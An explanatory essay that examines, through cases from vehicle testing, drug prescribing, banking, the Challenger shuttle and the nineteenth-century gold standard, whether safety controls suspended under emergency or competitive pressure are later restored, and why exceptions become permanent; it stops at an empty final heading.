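# Are safety controls relaxed under emergency or competitive pressure restored?

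## What counts as relaxing a safety control, and as restoring it?

Governments, companies and engineering programmes often suspend a safety rule, test or check in an emergency or because rivals are moving faster, and they usually describe the suspension as temporary. In March 2020 the British government let drivers postpone their vehicles' annual roadworthiness test (the MOT) by six months, and from 1 August that year it required the test on time again. Also in March 2020, the US Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA) stopped requiring doctors to examine patients in person before prescribing controlled drugs online. It extended that exception four times, and in December 2026 it adopted a permanent system that does not require the examination (DEA, 2026). Such exceptions have a long history in banking, medicine, spaceflight and software. They now matter for artificial intelligence (AI) too,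 because AI developers have made conditional safety promises and rewritten them several times since 2023.

### Terms

A safety control is a rule, test, check or reserve meant to stop harm before it happens. Examples are the MOT vehicle test and the capital that a bank must hold against losses. Relaxing a control means deciding to suspend, weaken or skip it, whether or not anyone announces the decision. A control is restored when it, or one at least as strong, is back in force and in use, so a rule that returns to the statute book but that nobody applies has not been restored.

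Forbearance is a regulator's choice not to enforce a rule that remains on the books. In *Forbearance* (2016), the political scientist Alisha Holland defined it as the "intentional and revocable nonenforcement of law", which excludes cases where regulators lack the means to enforce. In practice, unwillingness and inability overlap. In a March 2020 memo, the US Environmental Protection Agency told firms that it would not seek civil penalties for pollution monitoring and reporting missed because of the pandemic. In *Taking stock of COVID-19 deregulation* (2020), a survey of US rule changes published by the think tank Brookings, Shoshana Weissmann and Philip Wallach interpreted the memo as partly an admission that the agency's capacity had shrunk.

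Forbearance can also hide how much a control has weakened. In its annual economic survey, the Government of India (2021) gave the example of a bank with a capital ratio of 12% that renegotiates a tenth of its loans during a crisis. Under the ordinary rules, the bank would set money aside against those loans, and its ratio would fall. Under forbearance, it keeps reporting 12% while its actual capital cushion shrinks.

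An exception with an expiry date ends on that date unless someone renews it. An exception with an exit condition ends when a stated event occurs or a stated test is met. Rollover is the repeated renewal of an exception that has an expiry date. The British exemption had an expiry date from the start. The Department for Transport's *Motor Vehicles (Tests) (Amendment) (Coronavirus) Regulations 2020* set it at 30 September 2021, and ministers later brought it forward to 1 February 2021. Northern Ireland, which runs its own vehicle tests, relied on an exit condition when equipment repairs closed test lanes in January 2020. The minister at its Department for Infrastructure promised exemptions "until I am satisfied test centres are operating normally again", which left the minister as sole judge of whether the condition had been met. Weissmann and Wallach found that many US pandemic relaxations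 had expiry dates, while others had an exit condition, the end of the declared emergency.

### Six outcomes

The MOT exemption is a case of full restoration. By late June 2020 over 90% of garages were open and testing capacity had reached 70% of normal, according to the government announcement quoted in RAC Foundation's *Mandatory MOT tests to be reinstated* (2020). Ministers reinstated mandatory tests from 1 August without waiting for capacity to recover fully. Drivers whose tests fell due before that date kept their six-month exemption, so the last exemptions ran out at the end of January 2021, ten months after the first began.

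A control can also be restored and later relaxed again by a permanent rule. Small US banks may choose a simplified capital test, the community bank leverage ratio, which compares a bank's capital with its total assets. The pandemic relief law of 2020 cut the minimum to 8%, according to the National Law Review. The minimum later returned to 9%, so anyone counting in 2025 would have recorded a restoration. In April 2026 regulators lowered it to 8% again, this time permanently. The Federal Reserve's *Agencies finalize changes to enhance community bank leverage ratio* (2026) describes the change as a reduction of regulatory burden. The agencies made this cut through an ordinary rule that they had proposed five months earlier, so it is better treated as a new decision than as a continuation of the old exception, although the figure is the same.

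The DEA extended the pandemic exception that lets doctors prescribe controlled drugs online without first examining the patient in person in May 2023, October 2023, November 2024 and December 2025. In its *Fourth Temporary Extension of COVID-19 Telemedicine Flexibilities for Prescription of Controlled Medications* (2025), the agency said that patients and doctors had come to rely on the exception and that a sudden return to the old rule would create a "telemedicine cliff". It cited an estimate that more than 7 million of the 44.6 million controlled-drug prescriptions at 258 organisations in 2024 had involved no earlier in-person examination. Such reliance is one proposed cause of a ratchet, in which each crisis moves a rule in one direction and the rule does not move fully back when the crisis ends.

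The DEA then replaced the examination with a different control. DEA's *Special Registrations for Telemedicine and Limited State Telemedicine Registrations* (2026) requires doctors who prescribe without having met the patient to hold a special registration, check state databases of past prescriptions and keep fuller records. This counts as restoration if the new checks are at least as strong as the old examination. Nobody can tell yet, because the rule takes effect on 1 January 2027, a temporary authority to prescribe continues until 15 August 2027, and pharmacies need not report their data until 2028, nor prescribers until 2032. The agency also replaced a proposed nationwide database check, which it considered impracticable, with a check covering fewer states.

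Some exceptions become permanent after a review. Methadone, an opioid used to treat addiction to other opioids, came under tight US rules in 1972. *Methadone Take-Home Policies and Associated Mortality* reports that before the pandemic most patients had to take their dose under observation at a clinic five or six days a week. In March 2020 the federal agency in charge, the Substance Abuse and Mental Health Services Administration (SAMHSA), let clinics in consenting states send stable patients home with up to 28 days of doses, and less stable patients with up to 14. SAMHSA's *Medications for the Treatment of Opioid Use Disorder* (2024) made the change permanent.

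In the remaining outcome, which is the hardest to see from outside, the control stays in the written rules but people stop practising it. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident documented an example in its 1986 report. In June 1985, engineers examined a booster rocket from an April flight and found that, in a joint near the nozzle, one rubber seal had never sealed and hot gas had eroded its backup. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the booster project for the US space agency NASA, imposed a launch constraint, a formal bar on flying until engineers had either solved the problem or shown that it would not recur on the next flight. He then waived it for each of the next seven flights, the last of which ended in the Challenger accident. The Commission found that the senior managers at the readiness review for that last flight knew of neither the constraint nor the waivers.

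Mulloy did not think he had abandoned anything. He testified that a constraint obliged managers to address the problem at each flight review, and that they had done so. The constraint also arose from damage to a nozzle joint. A different type of joint failed on Challenger, and the tracking report listed no constraint for that type. The waivers are therefore better evidence of how a control becomes a formality than of what destroyed the shuttle.

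### Emergency pressure and competitive pressure

An emergency usually has an end that outsiders can see, such as when garages reopen or a government lifts its declaration. Whoever granted the exception must then justify continuing it. Competitive pressure may never end. A firm that shortens its tests because a rival releases products sooner will still have that rival next year, and the rival may cite the firm's shorter tests to justify its own. An expiry date can work under either kind of pressure, but a commitment to restore the control "when the pressure eases" is of little use if the firm's competitors are not going away.

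Deadlines resemble competition in this respect, because one always follows another. Two NASA officials told the Commission's interviewers that the agency had approved an earlier waiver of the rule requiring backup for critical parts so that a flight due within the week could go ahead. The official who signed the waiver denied that it was connected to the flight.

Emergencies can also become chronic. Northern Ireland's vehicle-test exemptions began with the repairs of January 2020. During the pandemic, the Department for Infrastructure extended existing certificates by four months (*Mallon announces four month extension of MOT temporary exemption certificates*, 2021). In 2024 a further round exempted five- and seven-year-old cars because drivers were waiting more than 100 days for a test. Kimmins (2025), in *Extending the use of Temporary Exemption Certificates*, renewed that round although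 waits had fallen to about 30 days. A year later Kimmins (2026), in a second statement titled *Extending the use of Temporary Exemption Certificates*, renewed it again, to 31 May 2027, for just under 88,000 cars. The average wait was then 32 days, within the 35-day target, but the minister expected it to stay there only if the exemptions lasted until two delayed test centres opened.

### When a control should not come back

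Suspending a control is a crude test of whether it was worth having. Brookings reported that some members of the US Congress argued in 2020 that if medicine and transport had worked well under the waivers, the underlying rules should go. The argument is sound where the harm is common enough to show up during the exception, but weak where the harm is rare. Six shuttle flights, for example, returned safely under Mulloy's waivers. If a control prevents an accident that would happen about once in 50 years, there is a 94% chance of getting through three years without the control and having no such accident (0.98 × 0.98 × 0.98), and we would learn almost nothing from that about whether the control was needed.

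Methadone is a better test, because the limits on take-home doses existed largely to prevent overdoses, and overdose deaths are common enough to measure. *U.S. states opting out of expanded methadone take-home policies and associated mortality* compared three states that adopted the exception and then withdrew it with 16 that kept it, from April 2020 to December 2022. It found no significant difference in methadone-related deaths, but with only three states in the withdrawal group, it could have missed a moderate effect.

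National figures are harder to interpret because the take-home exception and the pandemic began together. Methadone-involved deaths rose by about 115 in April 2020, according to *Racial, Ethnic, and Sex Differences in Methadone-Involved Overdose Deaths*, and then resumed their earlier decline. *Methadone-involved overdose deaths in urban and rural communities* found that after the change, deaths fell in the centres of large cities and rose in one category of rural county, with no change of trend elsewhere. SAMHSA's FAQ, *42 CFR Part 8 Final Rule*, cited research in which patients with more take-home doses were more likely to stay in treatment and less likely to use illicit opioids. Together, these findings make a reasonable case for leaving the old limits off, so counting every permanent relaxation as a failure would misjudge the methadone change. The rural figures are a reason to keep monitoring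 deaths.

### Counting what happened

Disasters are the easiest cases to find because they are investigated. The presidential commission on the Challenger accident took sworn testimony on individual waivers, but an exemption that ends on time doesn't prompt such an inquiry. A collection built from accident reports will therefore consist almost entirely of controls that were off when they were needed, and it cannot show how many others were restored.

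Restoring a control produces little documentation. Each renewal of the US prescribing exception required a new published rule with reasons, and each renewal in Northern Ireland required a ministerial statement. The British exemption ended under a revocation clause that ministers had written at the outset. They changed its date once, in July 2020, and it then took effect without a further rule. The testing agency's notice to drivers, DVSA's *Beat the rush by getting your MOT done this summer* (2020), now carries a banner withdrawing it as out of date. A search of documents will therefore find more renewals than restorations, even if restorations are more common.

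Official registers do not reliably show how many controls were restored. After losing a second shuttle, Columbia, in 2003, NASA reviewed its list of waived requirements and cut it from nearly 6,000 to about 500, as the journalist John Kelly (2005) reported in *NASA Cuts Down on Space Shuttle Safety Waivers*. Thousands of the entries concerned parts that no longer flew, systems that engineers had since redesigned, or procedures that no longer applied, and some were duplicates. Counting each deleted entry as a restored control would give about 5,500 restorations, although most of the deletions only cleared paperwork.

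Recent exceptions are also hard to classify because observation ends before the outcome is known, a problem statisticians call censoring. Under Northern Ireland's current exemption, the control has been neither restored nor permanently relaxed, and neither will happen before mid-2027 unless the minister acts sooner.

An invented example shows how much this matters. Suppose someone counts ten exceptions today. In four, the organisation restored the control, twice after one year and twice after two years. In two, it made the relaxation permanent, once after three years and once after four. All six began at least five years ago. The other four are still open; one is six years old, one is two years old, and two are one year old.

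| How to treat the four open exceptions | Calculation | Share restored |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as not restored | 4 of 10 | 40% |
| Leave them out | 4 of 6 | 67% |
| Trust the announcements and count them as restored | 8 of 10 | 80% |
| Look only at exceptions at least two years old, and at their first two years | 4 of 8 | 50% |
| Estimate the two-year share by survival analysis | 20% + (80% × 2/6) | 47% |

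Survival analysis, which medical researchers use when some patients are still alive at the end of a trial, calculates the restoration rate one year at a time. All ten exceptions were followed for a full first year, and two of the controls (20%) were restored in that year. Of the other eight exceptions, two are only a year old, so they drop out of the second-year calculation. Two of the remaining six controls were restored in the second year. Applying that one-third rate to the 80% not restored in the first year adds about 27 percentage points, so an estimated 47% of controls are restored within two years.

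Leaving out the open cases biases the count towards outcomes that happen quickly. An expiry date can restore a control within months, as the MOT exemption's did after ten months, while a permanent rule took nearly four years for methadone and more than six and a half for online prescribing. The recent exceptions that have finished will therefore be disproportionately those that ended with the control restored. Counting every open case as a failure creates the opposite bias, especially for exceptions that have barely begun. The survival estimate avoids both errors, but it assumes that the two youngest exceptions will go the way the older ones went. It also covers only two years, so it doesn't show what will happen to the exception that has already lasted six.

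## Why might a temporary exception become permanent?

The best-known explanation of why emergency measures outlast emergencies comes from the American economic historian Robert Higgs. *Crisis and Leviathan* (1987) sets out to explain why the US government was three to six times as large in the 1980s as in 1900, by the conventional measures that the book's publisher, the Independent Institute, cites. Only part of Higgs's argument applies to loosening safety controls, because he was writing about the growth of government power.

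### Higgs's ratchet

Higgs divided each episode into stages. Government grows at its ordinary pace until a crisis, such as a world war or the Great Depression, makes it expand suddenly. It stays large while the crisis lasts, then retreats only part of the way, and ordinary growth resumes from this new baseline. Higgs measured the retreat against the size government would have reached if its earlier growth had continued. He also required the gap to last, because if later growth slowed enough to close it, the crisis would have had only a passing effect.

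To tell whether an emergency permanently loosened a safety rule, we have to compare the rule with where it was already heading. Suppose a regulator inspects factories every 12 months and has been lengthening the interval by a month each year. In an emergency it raises the interval to 24 months, then cuts it to 18 three years later. Without the emergency, the interval would by then have been 15 months, so the emergency accounts for only three of the six extra months. If the interval keeps growing by a month a year, that three-month gap persists and the rule has ratcheted. If the regulator holds the interval at 18 months, the old trend would have reached that level after three more years, so the emergency only brought the change forward.

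Higgs thought that governments take command of the economy in a crisis partly because this hides costs. Paying soldiers enough to volunteer would raise everyone's taxes, whereas a draft puts much of the cost on the conscripts and keeps it out of the budget. He thought governments kept some of their new powers after the crisis mainly because people's beliefs had changed. People see that the disasters predicted by opponents of the controls did not happen. Officials get better at running the controls, and some people build careers on them, while hardly anyone learns how to make the old arrangements work better.

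The point about hidden costs applies almost unchanged to safety controls. When an organisation skips a test, it sees the time saved at once, but the added risk falls on people who may never learn that they bore it. Beliefs can change in the same way, since people who have worked for two years without a check and seen no accident will find warnings about it less convincing. But a growing government creates offices whose staff want to keep the new arrangement, while suspending an inspection gives the inspectors a reason to want it back. At least until those inspectors find other jobs, a loosened control should therefore be easier to reverse than an expanded power.

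A crisis can also tighten some rules while it loosens others. *Never Letting a Crisis Go to Waste*, which tested Higgs's idea on American pandemic rules, found that restrictions related to COVID-19 grew by 0.41% between 2019 and 2020 and by 0.72% over the following year. Weissmann and Wallach surveyed the many rules that were relaxed during the same pandemic. Both periods in the first study include the pandemic, so its figures show that restrictions grew but not whether they later declined.

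Some economists rejected Higgs's argument because they found crises that left no lasting rise in government spending. In the Independent Institute's *Underappreciated Aspects of the Ratchet Effect*, Higgs replied that he had never proposed a law that fits every case, and that the most important legacies of a crisis were institutions and beliefs. He gave the example of a generation of officials whose service in the Second World War left them with contacts and attitudes that influenced US foreign policy for decades. This is plausible, but it makes the hypothesis hard to refute, because anyone who finds no lasting rise in spending can look for a lasting change in attitudes instead. Safety controls allow a stricter test, because an investigator with access to the records can usually establish whether a rule is in force and whether anyone applies it.

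### Does the ratchet have a mechanism?

After the terrorist attacks of September 2001, civil libertarians warned that each emergency leaves the US president with more power than before. In *Accommodating Emergencies*, the law professors Eric Posner and Adrian Vermeule (2003) objected that nobody had identified what would prevent that power from being reduced again. They also thought the theory implausibly assumed that people who agree to emergency measures keep overlooking that the measures will last. They argued that long-term changes in technology and population were a more likely cause of growing presidential power. A later essay, *Terrorism and Democratic Recession*, lends them some support. It considered three ways terrorism might weaken a democracy and tentatively judged the use of emergency powers the least likely.

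Some emergency measures have been reversed, but reversal can take decades. *Defending Korematsu?* (Tushnet, 2003), which reassesses the US Supreme Court's approval of the wartime detention of Japanese Americans, gives free speech as an example. Around the end of the First World War, the Court let juries convict critics of government policy if their words tended to encourage lawbreaking. About half a century later, by the end of the 1960s, it allowed convictions only for advocacy that was meant to produce imminent lawless action and was likely to do so.

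Lee Epstein, Jeffrey Segal and Gary King counted Supreme Court decisions from 1941 to 1999. Among cases that made the front page of the New York Times, people alleging a violation of their rights won 60.4% in wartime and 56.3% in peacetime, a difference that was not statistically significant. Tushnet objected that such a count gives the detention of Japanese Americans no more weight than a much less important case. Counting restored safety controls has the same problem, since ten restored paperwork rules may matter less than one missing test.

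Tushnet (2004), in *Issues of Method in Analyzing the Policy Response to Emergencies*, replied to Posner and Vermeule. He accepted that the evidence for ratchets was weak, but he thought that many emergency measures were policies officials had wanted all along. In normal times, opponents hold such policies back. An emergency weakens the opposition, and officials can then exploit public fear and exaggerate the threat to get those policies adopted.

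Replying to Tushnet in *Emergencies and Political Change*, Posner and Vermeule (2004) disputed his pessimism but not his main conclusions. They argued that emergencies can dislodge bad arrangements as well as good ones, and credited the Civil War with the emancipation of slaves and the Great Depression with social security. They saw no reason to think politicians have worse motives in an emergency than at other times.

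Tushnet's argument provides the kind of mechanism Posner and Vermeule had asked for to explain why an exception would stay in place, at least for some exceptions. If managers already considered a test a waste of time, they still have a reason to suspend it after the emergency ends, even though they have lost their excuse. Exceptions should therefore last longer when the people who granted them already disliked the control than when they valued it. Those who disliked it may have been right, so a lasting exception is not in itself evidence of bad faith.

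The Patriot Act, which widened US surveillance and police powers in October 2001, offers evidence for both sides. *Emergency Lawmaking after 9/11 and 7/7* (Vermeule, 2008) showed that Congress gave the administration less than it had asked for. The administration wanted to detain foreigners indefinitely without court review, but Congress allowed only seven days, with review. House Republicans also insisted on expiry dates for many of the more controversial powers. When those dates arrived at the end of 2005, they forced a second debate, which supporters of the powers largely won. Congress extended the powers several times, then made most of them permanent with slight changes.

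Other exceptions survive because nobody has to do anything to keep them. According to the history site Bunk, a Senate committee in the 1970s found 470 provisions of US law that gave the president emergency powers, and four obsolete proclamations of emergency still in effect. Temple University's *Permanent Emergency* argues that democracies assume emergency powers will lapse but don't build in any way to make that happen. It adds that US presidents now routinely renew emergencies, so requiring a signature for renewal is a weak safeguard if people sign without thinking.

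### How organisations stop noticing an exception

An exception can become permanent without anyone wanting it to. The sociologist Diane Vaughan, who studied the decisions that led to the Challenger accident, called this process the normalization of deviance. Times Higher Education quoted her as saying that behaviour that looks deviant to outsiders "can become normal and acceptable to people inside the organisation".

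Her main example was the O-rings, the rubber seals in the joints of the shuttle's booster rockets. When engineers found that hot gas had damaged a seal, they recorded a possible danger, reviewed the evidence and formally accepted the risk, and the shuttle flew again. The next time they found damage, they compared it with the damage they had already accepted instead of with the original design standard. Through these small steps, the standard moved a long way over several years without anyone at NASA deciding that it should.

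The pattern of damage to NASA's flights made it easy for an exception to become permanent. Vaughan explains in *System Effects* that a damaged flight was often followed by one with little or no damage, which persuaded engineers that they had fixed the problem. They dismissed unusual damage as a freak event, and once damage became frequent, they considered it normal. NASA's four levels of pre-flight review did not help, because the reviewers relied on the project engineers for information and passed the same conclusion upwards. Vaughan found no cover-up; people at NASA knew about the damage and believed that following every procedure had made the flights safe.

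Schedule pressure did not override every safety concern. Vaughan noted that NASA stopped flights to repair clear dangers, such as a cracked fuel duct in a main engine. But it would not stop them for a long study of an ambiguous problem that the shuttle seemed to be surviving. Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study* recounts that when engineers warned about cold weather before Challenger's last flight, they lacked the data to persuade the managers.

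The shuttle had flown 24 times without an accident before Challenger's last launch, but that record was weaker evidence of safety than it seemed. If the chance of losing a shuttle were 1 in 50 per flight, the chance of 24 safe flights in a row would still be 62%. If the risk were 1 in 1,000, that chance would be 98%. The safe flights therefore favoured the lower risk by only about 1.6 to 1, while damage to a seal that was supposed to stay undamaged was evidence of a higher risk.

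In *Risk management in a dynamic society* (1997), the Danish safety researcher Jens Rasmussen put more weight on pressure than on belief. He described everyday work as movement within a space bounded by bankruptcy, unbearable workload and unsafe operation. Managers move away from bankruptcy by demanding efficiency, and staff move away from overwork by finding easier ways to do the job. Both bring the work closer to the boundary of safe operation, whose exact position people can only estimate. Safety campaigns push in the other direction, but the pressure to save money and effort continues after a campaign ends, so restoring a control once may not be enough.

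Rasmussen gave the example of the ferry that capsized at Zeebrugge in 1987. The shipyard had added equipment, lorries carried excess loads and the company let too many passengers aboard, all of which made the ship less stable. Time pressure, the design of the berth and the crew's working patterns changed how the ship docked. People in different departments made these choices, each trying to save time or money, and none could see how their choices combined.

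The other accidents that Rasmussen cited, including Bhopal and Chernobyl, were also disasters. He didn't include firms that faced the same pressure and stopped in time, so the examples show that drift happens but not how often. Rasmussen also warned against treating every broken rule as a symptom. Hardly anyone follows work rules to the letter, which is why civil servants can strike by obeying them. An investigator will therefore nearly always find a broken rule after an accident.

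### Who defends the exception, and who can still run the check?

People who gain from an exception have a reason to organise to keep it, while those who bear the risk are often numerous, scattered and unaware of it. People also defend an exception more strongly once they rely on it. Higgs quoted George Shultz and Kenneth Dam's observation that advocacy groups defend tax breaks more effectively than they campaigned for them, because people resent losing what they have come to expect. The DEA's warning of a "telemedicine cliff" appealed to this kind of reliance, although many of the patients who relied on the exception had a good medical reason to want it.

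Higgs thought the interest-group explanation was incomplete. If an exception benefits only a few people, an ambitious politician can win attention by exposing it, as Senator William Proxmire did with his Golden Fleece awards for wasteful spending. Higgs suspected that when no politician does this, it is because most voters do not mind the exception.

Interest groups can also push for a control to be restored. In Great Britain, private garages carry out MOT tests for a fee, so they had a commercial reason to want the tests back. In Northern Ireland, government centres do the testing, and each exemption shortened their queues. The contrast fits the interest-group explanation, but the Northern Irish centres also lacked capacity, and two cases are too few to separate the two explanations.

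An organisation may be unable to restore a suspended check, even when everyone wants it back, because it has lost the necessary people or skills. During the suspension, inspectors retire, move to other work or get out of practice, so restoring the check becomes harder every year. Something similar happened at NASA before Challenger, although no check was formally suspended. Vaughan described how the agency cut its safety staff while flights became more frequent, and how its own technical experts ended up supervising contractors from desks. The safety organisation could not run independent tests to challenge the engineers' conclusions.

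Northern Ireland's shortage of test lanes began before its exemptions, so it is not evidence that exemptions destroy capacity. A shortage does not always prevent a test from being restored, since Britain brought back its own test before capacity had fully recovered.

Since several of these mechanisms can operate at once, it helps to know what each would leave in the record.

| Mechanism | Evidence that it is at work | Evidence against it |
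|---|---|---|
| Changed beliefs | Former supporters of the control, who gain nothing from the exception, come to think the control unnecessary | Opinions are the same after the exception as before it |
| An earlier wish to drop the control | Those who suspended the control had tried to weaken it before the emergency | They had defended it, and it still did not return |
| Inaction | The exception has no expiry date, and nobody defends it when asked | People repeatedly argue for renewing it |
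| Normalization of deviance | Each approval relies on the last one, and the limit moves without new tests | Each change follows a test that could have gone the other way |
| Drift under pressure | Checks shrink when budgets and deadlines tighten, and recover when they ease | Checks shrink just as much where there is no such pressure |
| Organised beneficiaries | Groups that gained from the exception lobby for it, and officials adopt their requests | The control returns despite the lobbying, or the exception lasts although nobody gains much |
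| Lost capacity | Officials try to restore the control and fail for lack of staff or equipment | Staff and equipment are ready, and the control stays off |

Changed beliefs are the hardest of these to interpret, because people may have had good reasons to change their minds, such as the mostly reassuring studies of methadone deaths.

### What pushes controls back

Concern for their reputation gives organisations a reason to restore a control. A company that skips its checks may lose customers, and a government that breaks its promises may pay more to borrow. This borrowing cost is central to the economic theory of why governments that suspended gold payments often resumed them. But reputation provides this incentive only if outsiders can see that the control is off. If forbearance hides a bank's losses, the bank keeps its reputation until outsiders discover the bad loans.

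Liability has a similar weakness. An injured person can sue a company that skipped a test, but must usually show that skipping it caused the injury, which is difficult when the harm is rare or slow to appear. If a regulator granted the exception, the company can also argue that it did only what the regulator allowed. Where liability is a strong force, companies will probably keep running a check after the regulator waives it, and insurers will probably charge more to those that stop.

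People can learn from harm that they should restore a control, but only if they find out what went wrong, which officials may prefer to hide. Tushnet recounted that in 1942, one of several Nazi saboteurs who had landed in the United States went straight to the federal authorities, who did nothing for a few days, then arrested the group and boasted of the FBI's skill in catching it. Officials feared that a public trial would expose the truth, so they used a military tribunal instead. Tushnet also distinguished wars, after which people usually reassess emergency measures, from lasting conditions such as crime or terrorism, where they may never get that opportunity.

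After the Challenger accident, NASA reviewed its list of critical parts, redesigned some of them and gave engineers and astronauts a larger role in launch decisions. But it never gave its new safety office the direct authority that the presidential commission had called for, and safety offices at its centres still got their money from the activities they oversaw. Vaughan attributed the loss of other improvements over the years partly to budget decisions by the White House and Congress.

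Even a lasting lesson can be too narrow. Tushnet observed that judges and scholars tend to rule out the last generation's mistakes, but each new threat brings measures that the old lessons do not cover. NASA's engineers stopped accepting damaged O-rings, but over the following years they came to accept insulating foam breaking off during launch, and in 2003 a piece of that foam destroyed Columbia.

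## Why did governments that suspended gold payments often return to them?

In the nineteenth century, anyone who held a Bank of England note could normally exchange it at the Bank for a fixed weight of gold. This right, called convertibility, limited the amount of money in circulation, because a bank that issued too many notes would run out of gold. Governments suspended convertibility in major wars so they could pay for part of their spending with new notes. Britain and the United States both returned to it years later at the old price of gold, although doing so hurt many of their citizens.

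### Britain, 1797 to 1821

In February 1797 a French invasion threatened, people rushed to withdraw money from country banks, and the Bank of England's gold ran low. On 26 February the government released the Bank from its duty to pay in gold. The order recommended resuming by 24 June, but the suspension lasted 24 years.

*The Gold Standard as a Rule* (Bordo and Kydland, 1992) describes how a suspension of gold payments meant to last four months lasted 24 years. The Bank of England lent freely to the government during the war, the pound lost value abroad, and the Bank repeatedly asked for extensions. In 1810 a parliamentary committee blamed the pound's fall on the Bank's notes and recommended resuming gold payments in two years, even if the war continued. Ministers refused. After peace came in 1815, the Bank asked for further postponements in 1816 and 1818 as each new date for resumption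 approached. In 1819 Parliament passed a law restoring gold payments in stages, with full payment due by May 1823. The Bank completed the return in 1821.

To restore the pound's old value in gold, the government repaid some of its debt to the Bank, and the Bank withdrew notes from circulation. Prices fell, which hurt anyone in debt. If prices fall by a fifth, a farmer who owes £100 has to sell 25% more wheat to repay it. Farmers and Birmingham manufacturers wanted to return to gold at a lower value of the pound, which would have required a smaller fall in prices, but Parliament refused.

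The British government did not behave as if it were free to print money for good, although an observer in 1818 might reasonably have called the suspension of gold payments permanent. It had lasted 21 years by then, three of them after the war ended. According to Bordo and Kydland, new money covered only about 1.5% of the cost of the war, while taxes covered 58% and borrowing most of the rest. *The Bank Restriction Act and the regime shift to paper money, 1797–1821* (2019) attributes the success of the suspension to the Bank's reputation.

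### The Bank Charter Act letters

The Bank Charter Act of 1844 added a second control. The Bank of England could issue £14 million of notes backed by government debt, and had to hold gold against every further note. In the financial panics of 1847, 1857 and 1866, ministers wrote to the Bank allowing it to exceed the limit on notes not backed by gold, but the notes remained convertible throughout.

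The limit made panics worse. Huang and Thomas (2016), in *The ghost of crises past, present and future*, explained that the Act had divided the Bank into one department that issued notes and another that made loans. The lending department could run out of notes while the issuing department still had plenty of gold, and people who saw this coming rushed to get notes first. The letter of 25 October 1847 calmed the panic so quickly that the Bank never had to exceed the limit. The government withdrew the letter on 23 November, according to Hansard, the record of parliamentary debates.

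In 1857 the Bank did exceed the limit. A banking collapse in the United States had spread to Britain, and by mid-November the lending department's reserve had fallen by nearly 90%, to £581,000 (Neumann 2016, *The Nightmare before Christmas*). After the government's letter of 12 November, the Bank transferred £2 million of extra notes to its lending department. The Chancellor of the Exchequer told the Commons that no more than £928,000 of this had reached the public and none of it was still in use by 1 December (Hansard). The Bank's accounts in The London Gazette still included the £2 million on 9 December. By 30 December the notes backed by debt were back at the legal limit, which had risen to £14,475,000.

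Ministers had made this exception expensive to use by requiring the Bank, in their letter, to keep its interest rate at 10% or more, the highest in its history, so that the relaxation would not be "extended beyond the actual necessities of the occasion". Parliament then debated a bill to legalise what the Bank had done. Under the bill, the exception would end as soon as the Bank cut its rate below 10%, or at the latest 28 days after Parliament first met in 1858. According to Hansard, the MP Malins objected that traders could not survive such a rate, and another MP, Spooner, feared that the Bank would keep the rate high just to keep its right to issue extra notes. On 24 December, six weeks after the letter, the Bank cut its rate to 8% and withdrew the extra notes.

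The 1866 letter, which followed the failure of the lender Overend, Gurney & Company, again set a minimum rate of 10%. It also said that profits from lending under its authority would go to the public, after a fair charge for the Bank's risk and trouble. Schneider (2021), in *The politics of last resort lending and the Overend & Gurney crisis*, found that the Bank stayed within the limit on paper, and so kept its profits, by borrowing other banks' notes overnight and returning them each morning. One London bank lent it between £80,000 and £200,000 a night from 15 May to 6 June. The Bank made £970,015 in that half-year, 38% more than in the same months of 1865.

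These letters worked as an escape clause, a provision for suspending a rule in stated circumstances, although the Act itself did not include it. Sir Robert Peel, the prime minister behind the Act, had expected that a crisis might force ministers to break it. William Cotton, then the Bank's governor, recalled Peel telling him, "I dare say men will be found willing to assume such a responsibility". In 1873 the Chancellor, Robert Lowe, tried to put the exception into law. His bill would have allowed extra notes if two ministers and the Bank's two governors agreed that there was a panic, that interest rates had reached 12% and that exchange rates favoured Britain. The Spectator gave one argument for the bill, that "it makes a necessity legal", and four against. One objection was that it gave people who were not accountable for the decision a vote on suspending an Act of Parliament.

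The limit was restored every time, but it is not clear that it should have been. Peel admitted in 1847 that the Act had failed in its aim of preventing panics. Huang and Thomas thought that later panics, in 1878 and 1890, were milder because people expected ministers to suspend the limit if necessary.

### The United States, 1862 to 1879

During the Civil War the US government paid some of its bills with greenbacks, paper notes that holders could not exchange for gold. Congress presumed that the notes would later become convertible but set no date. In 1866, a year after the war, it began to withdraw them. Prices fell, the public protested, and in 1868 Congress stopped the withdrawals. In 1873 it put $26 million of withdrawn notes back into circulation.

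In 1875 an outgoing Congress voted, by a majority of one, to resume gold payments on 1 January 1879. The 1876 presidential election put the plan in doubt, but Rutherford Hayes, who supported resumption, won by one electoral vote. Payments resumed on schedule, nearly 14 years after the Civil War ended. Bordo and Kydland cited the historian Irwin Unger's view that a victory for Samuel Tilden, Hayes's main opponent, might have changed the date but would not have prevented the return to gold.

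Investors seem to have agreed. The economist Charles Calomiris compared bonds that paid in gold with bonds that paid in greenbacks to estimate how much investors expected greenbacks to rise in value. For most of the period from 1869 to 1878, their expectations were close to the actual change. One of the two exceptions was the first half of 1876, when the election threatened the return to gold payments.

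### The gold standard as a contingent rule

Bordo and Kydland argued that Britain, the United States and France had followed a contingent rule. Under this rule, a government kept the price of gold fixed but could suspend payments during a major war and a period of adjustment afterwards. It then had to resume payments at the old gold price, even if this meant forcing other prices down. A financial panic also justified a shorter exception, like those the Bank Charter Act letters allowed.

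Such a rule addresses a problem of trust. Before a government borrows, it wants lenders to believe that it will repay them in money that has kept its value, but once it has spent the loan, it can reduce the real value of its debt by printing money. Lenders know this, so they charge more or refuse to lend. If the government promises convertibility, lenders can easily check whether it is keeping its promise, but an absolute promise could leave it unable to pay for a war.

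Lenders can accept an exception if they can see the emergency and believe the government did not create it as an excuse. War can qualify because a government can hardly fake one, even if it chose to fight. By contrast, Bordo and Kydland saw a breach of the rule in President Franklin Roosevelt's 1933 devaluation of the dollar, which was meant to raise prices. They also thought a rule should have few exceptions, because a long list makes it harder for the public to tell whether the government intends to keep its promise.

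They counted Britain's postponements after 1815 as departures from the rule, but treated its eventual return as evidence that the rule mattered most. This makes their theory hard to test. If a government that returns six years late still counts as following the rule, only one that never returns, or returns at a different gold price, clearly breaks it.

Bordo and Kydland's evidence also comes mainly from the countries that kept their promises best. Italy suspended gold payments in 1866, resumed them in 1883 and suspended them again in 1894, and Argentina also alternated between suspension and resumption. In an earlier version of their paper, Bordo and Kydland (1990) acknowledged that other countries had often treated the rule more as a desirable goal.

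### When does it pay to return?

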